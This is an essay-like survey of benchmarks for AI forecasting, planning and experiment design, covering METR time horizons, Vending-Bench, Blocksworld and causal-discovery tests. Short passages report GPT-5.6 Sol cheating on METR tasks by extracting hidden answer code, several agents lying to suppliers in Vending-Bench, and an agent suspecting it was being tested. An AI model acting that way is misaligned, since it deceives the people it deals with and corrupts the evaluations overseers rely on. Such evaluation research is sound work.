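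*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in two field trials that recorded actual vaccinations. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised Covid-19 vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the sample used for testing. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After the models were adjusted using a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants, they matched the vaccination rates closely, but their estimates of the payment's effect followed the pilot's errors. The effect in the pilot was 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot alone estimated it at 1.6 to 2.8.

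However, those trials could not have shown that a good model was accurate. Across the five Swedish treatments, the pilot-trained models had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, while a forecast of no effect had an error of 2.3 points. Chance variation in the human results alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points. Batistoni and colleagues also caution that GPT-4o, which estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points without being trained on the trial's data, may already have been exposed to the published result.

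Newer models have done considerably better on economics experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results came out after the models' cut-off dates, and the models had no web access. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. If exam scores have an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points.

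| Forecast, for 862 effects in 21 papers released from May 2026 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, less than one point on that exam. Its squared error was 47% lower than that of a forecast of no effect, so it passes the test that the vaccination campaigns above were designed to fail. It exaggerated effects mildly, with a slope of 0.86 for the line relating results to forecasts, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. True accuracy is somewhat better than the table suggests, because part of each error is chance variation in the experiment. Among effects with known standard errors, subtracting this part lowered GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015.

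The sample is selective. Models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, but only 1,459 of those questions matched a reported result closely enough to use. Vivalt also favoured studies with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to forecast. Leakage is less of a concern than usual because Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each result, and the models still beat the average-effect baseline when up to half the papers were removed, starting with those the models predicted best.

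### How much of the accuracy comes from the treatment

A model might predict an experiment's result without considering the treatment. Some outcomes rarely change and some groups of patients respond to almost any treatment, so knowing which outcome was measured and who took part may be enough for a decent guess. Vivalt's baselines don't rule this out.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested for it by hiding the treatment. Models predicted the difference in outcome between two groups in a clinical trial, once with the full description and once without the drug's name and details. Koyun defines interventional skill as the share of the error that disappears when the model learns what the drug is:

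interventional skill = 1 − (error with the drug shown ÷ error with the drug hidden)

The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials. Errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that a baseline of predicting the average effect of earlier trials has an error of 100. Claude Sonnet 5's error was 54 with the drug hidden and 43 with it shown, giving an interventional skill of 0.20 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.31). It achieved about four fifths of its improvement over the baseline without being told the drug. A conventional machine-learning model trained on earlier trials did worse when it was given the drug's identity, with an interventional skill of −0.12, though its overall accuracy looked respectable.

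The measure probably understates what models know about drugs, since the rest of the description gives clues to the drug even when its name is hidden. A smaller Claude model guessed the hidden drug's class correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions also responded sensibly to other changes. They changed sign in 86% of cases when Koyun swapped the two groups, and they were worse when an unrelated drug was named than when the drug was hidden.

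Memory is harder to rule out, because almost all the trials predate the Claude models' training cut-offs and some of the results may have been in Claude Sonnet 5's training data. Koyun could check this only with an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 217 comparisons from after that model's cut-off. Llama's interventional skill on these comparisons was 0.01, but the interval from −0.10 to 0.12 is too wide to be conclusive. Applying Koyun's method to Vivalt's economics questions would be valuable, because those results are not in the models' training data.

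Laboratory science looks harder still, at least for the models of late 2025. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the results or how confident they said they were.

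A decision maker needs to know when to trust a forecast, and the evidence is mixed on how well models' stated ranges show this. In Vivalt's study, ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 75% to 83% of them for five of the six models, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. In Koyun's study, 90% ranges from Claude Sonnet 5 contained only 70% of results. Forecasts that are well calibrated in one field may therefore be poorly calibrated in another.

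### Asking for a causal forecast directly

Most decisions can't be tested in a simulator or a trial. For these, FutureSearch proposes a "decision forecast", in which the forecaster predicts the outcome of each option, with instructions meant to prevent reasoning about why the decision was made. The forecaster must imagine being in the room with the decision maker and treat each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. For a grant, the options might be to donate nothing, $100 or $1,000, and the forecast should account for other donors who are influenced by the first donor's choice.

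FutureSearch restricts the method to decisions that meet four conditions:

- One specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to ask what would bring its members round.
- That person supplies the context, such as the grant application.
- The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to predict how the world will change first, and the choice becomes evidence about those changes.
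- The decision is hard to reverse. If a "no" this month could become a "yes" next month, the two options blur together.

Grants usually meet all four conditions. The AI pause fails the first because it depends on a whole legislature, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not fixed that example.

The conditions are sensible, but they don't remove every common cause. A funder with good judgment gives money to projects that would have done well anyway, and a forecaster who reads "full funding" as a sign of quality will overstate the money's effect. The instruction to treat each option as a hypothetical should discourage this, but whether it does has to be tested.

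FutureSearch describes its underlying forecaster as validated and points to a track record. The track record is evidence of the forecaster's general accuracy, but the causal hierarchy theorem shows why it can't be extended to the effects of actions without further evidence. To support the decision forecasts themselves, FutureSearch read the model's reasoning and judged it to be as good as a great human adviser's. It reports no comparison of these forecasts with known effects, so its claim that the risk of a misleading correlation "has effectively been removed" is premature.

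Experts Alexander spoke to suggested another approach, in which the forecaster makes a conditional forecast for every combination of background facts, such as whether the economy is already weak or the country is at war, and then combines the forecasts. This applies the adjustment formula to judgments instead of data. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. The result still depends on choosing the right facts, and including one that the decision itself changes would repeat the blood-pressure mistake. Alexander mentions at least one company that tries something similar but cites no studies of how well it works.

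The methods above could test both approaches. An evaluator could ask the same model ForecastBench-Sim's vaccination questions with and without FutureSearch's instructions, and compare the predicted effects with the replays. A funder could also choose by lottery among applications it finds equally deserving. If funding is predicted to raise a project's chance of success from 30% to 50%, about 90 funded and 90 unfunded projects would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large.

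## Testing plans and their execution

A system that can forecast the effect of each action still has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Such a plan can be easier to score than a causal forecast. If the evaluator knows all the rules of the environment, a program can carry out the plan and check whether it reaches the goal.

### Plans that a program can check

In formal planning, a state is a list of the facts true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Researchers usually write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning programs can read.

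The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses a version with four actions: picking a block up from the table, unstacking it from another block, putting it down on the table, and stacking it on another block. The hand holds one block at a time. It can take a block only if that block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it, and can stack a block only on a clear one. The prompt states all these rules, whereas in games such as ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the game's rules.

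Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A validator is a program that goes through a plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state.

| Action | Preconditions checked | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | Hand empty, C on A, C clear | Hand holds C, A clear |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
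| 3. Pick up B | Hand empty, B on the table, B clear | Hand holds B |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C clear | B on C |
| 5. Pick up A | Hand empty, A on the table, A clear | Hand holds A |
| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear | A on B, B on C |

A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken. It is valid if it is executable and ends in a state where the goal holds. The six-step plan above is valid. A plan that began by picking up A would not be executable, because C is on top of A. A plan that moved C to the table and then put A on B would be executable but not valid, because B would still be on the table.

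An optimal plan is a valid plan with the fewest possible steps. Here the optimal plan has six steps, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Most tests of language models accept any valid plan. In Blocksworld, a valid plan is much easier to find than an optimal one, because every problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up.

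That trick may be in a language model's training data, so a high score could come from recall. Evaluators therefore replace words such as "block" and "stack" with random strings. A classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal rules, solves the renamed problem exactly as before. If a language model's score drops, the model was relying on the meaning of the words.

### How language models caught up with classical planners

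*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 and BLOOM, two early language models, on Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, most of which could be solved in eight steps or fewer. The models did poorly at finding valid plans and at finding optimal ones. A preliminary group of people scored 70% at finding optimal plans.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering. Given one worked example, o1 solved 247 of 600 problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the Blocksworld planning task with its terms renamed. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, compared with 82 seconds for o1.

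Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and got much better results. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes per task: LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners of the 2023 competition.

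| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Corrêa and colleagues added in a later version, solved more tasks than any of the three planners. That lead depends on the mix of tasks. In two domains with repetitive solutions, collecting spanners and making sandwiches, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of 90 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156. On tasks that involve coordinating several planetary rovers, the planner solved 31 and Gemini 16. The paper's title, which says "rival", is therefore fairer than its abstract,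 which says "outperforms".

After the renaming, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names, so it may still have relied partly on recall. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognition can't be the main reason its score fell so little.

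Classical planners are still much better at finding optimal plans, and they typically need seconds on a single processor, while the language models need clusters of expensive chips. This comparison predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what language models can now do.

### Timing tasks on people

In Blocksworld, nothing unexpected happens while a plan is being carried out. But an agent fixing a program may find that its first repair exposes another fault that it could not have planned for. Long tasks like this test planning, execution and replanning together, and evaluators need a way to measure their difficulty.

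In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. They work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

1. Hire professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and time them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
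2. Have an agent attempt each task six times, and score the attempts automatically.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is the same S-shaped function σ that psychological testing uses, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the human time and β is the slope, then

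P(success) = σ(β log₂(h/t))

An agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has a σ(1.2), or about 77%, chance of success on a one-hour task, which is two doublings shorter. On a 16-hour task, two doublings longer, its chance is 23%. The agent's 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is only about 48 minutes. On the same curve the 99% horizon would be about 70 seconds, so "a 4-hour horizon" is a poor guide to what someone can safely leave to the agent unsupervised. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the results.

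The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the people it times are new to each task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner.

Tasks of the same length can have very different success rates, even if the average is 50%. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes retrying less useful. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, three attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. If only the mixed third have that chance, three attempts succeed on about 63% of tasks.

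### What the latest horizons are worth

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which came out before METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake in March. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a June 2026 evaluation by METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
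| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The growth is very large, but the intervals for the latest models are too wide to rank them. The test now has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, using estimates for the others. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

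Another weakness is that a time-horizon estimate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives over 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know what the agent will deliver, but it can hide ability, since an agent that cheats might also have been able to complete the task honestly.

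The vertical scale has problems too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate from data how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI systems, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curves also predicted success on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version. Nobody knows what shape the relationship takes for tasks that last weeks.

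The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. In the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the enlarged set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, down from 165 days with the old set. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

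METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the added tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. A long horizon on programming tasks evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of research work.

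### Running a simulated business

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep pursuing one goal through thousands of decisions, where a bad order in March can leave it short of cash in June. In the best known, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, moves it to the machine and sets prices. Demand varies with the weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

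An agent that does nothing is a useful baseline. The machine costs $2 a day, so an idle agent runs out of money after 250 days, and the simulation ends once the agent has missed more than ten daily payments in a row. The following averages, each over five or six runs, include newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Agent's model | Developer | Average final balance |
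|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |
| Doing nothing | – | $0 |

With so few runs, small gaps in results are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Claude Opus 5, which is larger than its lead over Opus 5.5. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models is stronger evidence. Cost also matters, since a run with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra.

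Early agents often failed by collapsing. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed its orders had arrived, then tried and failed to restock the machine. Waiting for the delivery would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that it was closing the business, and later sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees". The run lasted about 18 simulated days.

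The best recent agents keep working steadily all year and differ from the others mostly in how cheaply they buy. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, says it placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The agent also suspected throughout that it was in a test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and recalled from the benchmark's own paper how the simulation calculates demand. That recall is a form of leakage, though it evidently didn't help much.

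The final balance doesn't separate honest profits from dishonest ones, though a buyer choosing an agent would want to know about dishonesty. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned the most, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score.

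Other benchmarks simulate larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions RetailBench, which covers a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench, with up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Because a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well, some of these tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions. (Andon Labs has agents run real businesses too.)

### Why small errors don't always add up

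Errors compound in execution as they do in prediction. If any error ruins the task, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step gets through 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Over the 3,000 messages of a short Vending-Bench run, the same calculation gives a chance of about one in 12 trillion. Agents certainly make mistakes in such runs but often still finish with a profit, so most of their mistakes can't be fatal.

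An agent is much more likely to finish a long task if it can repair its errors. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Better recovery can therefore help on long tasks as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons that time horizons have grown.

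However, a model that checks its own work can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which models asked to reconsider their answers changed some correct ones to wrong ones. If the agent above also does this to one correct step in every 200, its chance of getting all 100 steps right falls from 90% to about 55%. The paper also cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the later error rate of models that answered without reasoning first, while the accuracy of Qwen3, which did reason first, stayed fairly stable up to turn 100. An evaluator should therefore count the errors a model corrects separately from the correct answers it makes wrong.

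A time horizon already reflects an agent's recovery from errors, because METR scores only how the attempt ends. The simplest model of such data assumes a constant risk, per minute of human time, of an error that the agent never repairs. Success rates would then have a half-life, as in the title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 50% horizon is about 55 minutes, so a constant risk would put its 80% horizon at about 18 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 20. But this is only one agent, and the 4-hour agent above would not fit, because a constant risk would put its 80% horizon at 77 minutes, not 48.

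### Ability to plan and willingness to use it

Claude Fable 5.2's small orders could mean that it can't plan a large purchase, or that it can but didn't. The balance alone doesn't distinguish the two. Measures of goal-directedness are meant to show how far a system's behaviour serves a goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the idea, due to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict what the system does. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The evaluator builds a set of imaginary mice that all want the cheese but pursue it with different degrees of consistency, and are otherwise as random as possible. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the best-fitting imaginary mouse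 predicts the real one than a coin toss does:

MEG = average of ln(probability from the best-fitting mouse) − ln(1/2)

The best fit goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, and the coin toss's is −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score is 0 if the mouse moves at random or if its movements can't affect whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would fix this.

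MEG alone doesn't separate willingness from ability. A mouse with perfect eyesight that wanders off a fifth of the time scores 0.19. If the evaluator records only where the cheese really was, a mouse that always heads for where it thinks the cheese is, but sees it on the wrong side a fifth of the time, gets the same score. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to know what each mouse saw.

With a language model, the evaluator can test the necessary skills separately. Everitt and colleagues proposed this in 2025, using simpler subtasks to estimate what a model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A simple version of the measure is

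(actual score − baseline score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − baseline score)

Suppose separate tests of bargaining and ordering imply that an agent could earn $12,000 on Vending-Bench, but it earns $6,000. Measured against a baseline of doing nothing, it used half of its ability. The ratio doesn't explain the shortfall. The agent may have held back because it suspected a test, or it may be unable to combine the skills it shows in separate tests. Running the simulation again without the signs of a test would help distinguish between these explanations.

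## Testing how a system chooses experiments

The Blocksworld prompt includes the effect of every action, but a manager whose greenhouse yields have fallen has to run experiments, which cost money, to find out which setting caused the drop. Early tests of causal reasoning did not require experiments, because each question already contained all the evidence.

### Written questions about causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about variables with names such as A, B and C. For each question, the system must decide whether a causal claim has to be true, given which variables are correlated, which are independent, and that there are no hidden variables. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, then A and B must both cause C, because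 if C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated too.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test are true, so a program that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if most of a model's "yes" answers are correct and it finds most of the true claims. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing. A version of GPT-3 trained on the questions scored 86, but its score fell to 47 when the variables were called Z, Y and X instead of A, B and C.

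Newer models do much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini instructions for the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that infers causal links by checking which variables are independent of each other. The model scored 66 with one prompt for the whole procedure and 84 with four prompts that covered it in stages. Because the prompts supplied the method, these scores mostly show that the model can follow a known procedure.

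CLadder, also from 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. A typical question describes causal relationships, gives some probabilities, and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a model has to identify the causal structure from the text and then calculate the answer.

Recent models score above 90% on CLadder, but it is unclear how much of this reflects causal reasoning. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a simple program that averages many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right. For many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities in the text is enough to find the answer. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and causal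 structure from the questions, five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities they needed, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues think the models were trained on CLadder questions and learned the question generator's patterns. On CounterBench, a similar test from another group, leading models scored only 49% to 52%, close to guessing. But the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so the models can't simply be using the same patterns as the forest. The safest conclusion is that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

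Even a written question without such shortcuts doesn't test whether a system can decide what to compare and then collect the data, as an investigator must, because the question states the relevant comparison and supplies the numbers.

### Hiding a causal model and pricing the evidence

An evaluator can test this by building a simulated system and letting the agent experiment on it. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten such environments, including a spreading disease and a population of predators and prey, and allowed ten experiments in each. They scored each experiment by its expected information gain, which is how much its result reduces uncertainty about the hidden model on average:

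expected information gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

For example, suppose an agent studying the two coins from earlier thinks it equally likely that coin X sets coin Y and that a hidden coin sets both. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it turns X to heads, there is a 75% chance that Y shows heads, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and a 25% chance that Y shows tails, which leaves none because it shows that the hidden coin sets both. The expected gain is 1 − 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.31 bits.

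Gandhi and colleagues compared the agent's choice with the best of 100 random experiments. They also had the agent explain its findings to a second model, which then made predictions without running any experiments. One of the models they tested chose relatively uninformative experiments but still predicted well in some environments. Researchers still use the benchmark, although *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) leaves out two environments because a language model plays the human participants in them.

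BoxingGym limits the number of experiments but doesn't charge for them, so an agent never has to choose between a large experiment and several small ones. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds prices for experiments.

1. Generate a hidden causal model and a large population that obeys it. In the linear version, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise.
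2. Tell the agent the variables' names (random strings), their ranges, which of them it can set, its budget, and the prices. Observing a member of the population costs less than experimenting on one.
3. Let the agent buy data. For an experiment, it chooses the sample size, the variables to set and two settings to compare. The simulator randomly splits the sample between the two settings.
4. Have the agent submit the direct causes of an outcome Y and the size of each effect.
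5. Check the answer against the hidden model. For each wrong variable, go back through the agent's experiments to find the first step that failed. The agent may never have tested the variable, may have tested it without holding the others fixed, may have used too few samples, or may have misread good evidence.

The usual budget is five times the estimated cost of a competent strategy. With that budget, a simple scripted procedure found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. With a fifth of that budget, it succeeded in only 79. A shortage of money therefore doesn't explain an agent's failure on the usual budget.

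### Direct and total effects

Suppose that raising X1 by 1 raises X2 by 2, that raising X2 by 1 raises Y by 3, and that X1 affects Y only through X2.

| Experiment | Change in Y |
|---|---|
| Raise X1 by one and leave X2 alone | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Raise X1 by one and hold X2 fixed | 0 |
| Raise X2 by one and hold X1 fixed | 3 |

The total effect of X1 on Y is 6, but its direct effect is 0, because all of its influence passes through X2. An agent that changes X1 without holding X2 fixed gets a large, repeatable effect, and may wrongly report X1 as a direct cause. A controlled experiment, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed, avoids this mistake.

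The agent could also make the opposite mistake. If X1 had a direct effect of −6 on Y, its direct and indirect effects would cancel out. Changing X1 alone would then leave Y unchanged, and the agent might drop X1 even though it directly affects Y.

Decision makers sometimes need to know the total effect of a change rather than its direct effect. Someone who can change only X1 should expect Y to rise by 6, even though the direct effect is 0. Liu and colleagues ask for direct effects because finding them requires control over the other variables, so their scores don't measure how well agents estimate the total effects that most plans depend on.

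### How large an experiment has to be

Noise can hide a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the effect, each of the two groups needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

samples. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% target. With noise of 10 and an effect of 3, n is about 174, so the whole experiment takes about 348 samples. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

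With 20 samples in each group, the experiment would detect this effect about 16% of the time. An agent that ruled out the variable whenever the result was not significant would usually rule it out by mistake.

Holding other variables fixed also reduces the number of samples an experiment needs. Suppose the agent is testing another variable, X3, which has a direct effect of 3, and lets X2 vary with a standard deviation of 4. X2's effect on Y is also 3, so its variation adds noise of 3 × 4 = 12 to Y. The total noise, including the existing 10, is √(10² + 12²), or 15.6. Each group then needs about 425 samples, compared with 174 if X2 is held fixed.

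The benchmark itself is much less demanding. Its noise is low enough that a typical controlled comparison needs only about seven samples per group, so systems rarely fail there because a single good experiment requires too many samples.

### Agents test too little and control too little

In a study published in November 2026, Liu and colleagues ran 13 models through 6,727 episodes, 3,802 with linear effects and 2,925 with nonlinear ones. Of the errors they could trace, they attributed 94.4% to experimental design in the linear episodes and 84.5% in the nonlinear ones. In errors of this kind, the agent went wrong before it had adequate evidence to interpret.

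A smaller experiment supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ready-made data for 15 hidden models. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 cases when the data came from controlled experiments, but in nine when the experiments left the other variables free. Sonnet could usually interpret good evidence but often failed to detect that evidence was unsuitable, even though it was allowed to obtain more.

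The 94.4% figure needs two qualifications. Most of the errors come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of them. The only other model with more than 100 is GPT-5.6 Terra, with 134. The figure also counts only experiments as evidence. But every variable in these simulations is visible, so an agent can also find direct effects by regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several variables in observed data.

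Liu and colleagues ran that regression on the data each agent had already bought. When they counted a correct result as evidence the agent possessed, the share of errors due to missing or weak evidence fell from 94% to 31%. In 80% of the episodes they checked, the agent had bought enough data. The problem is therefore broader than experimental design. The agents could afford both methods but generally failed to make a valid comparison with either.

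In the linear setting, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of episodes in which agents identified exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. Agents improved by testing more variables rather than by designing better experiments. They ran no controlled experiments below the largest budget, and at that budget they ran one in only 15% of episodes. Testing a variable without holding the others fixed often works, because it does little harm when no variable lies between a cause and the outcome. When effects were curved, agents did run more controlled experiments as the budget grew, with the typical number rising from 4 to 14.

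Agents given four basic statistical tools did better on the smallest budget than agents without tools did on the largest, because the tools let them use observations that took up little of the budget. Tools for checking causal structure made almost no difference, probably because the agents had no sound conclusions to check.

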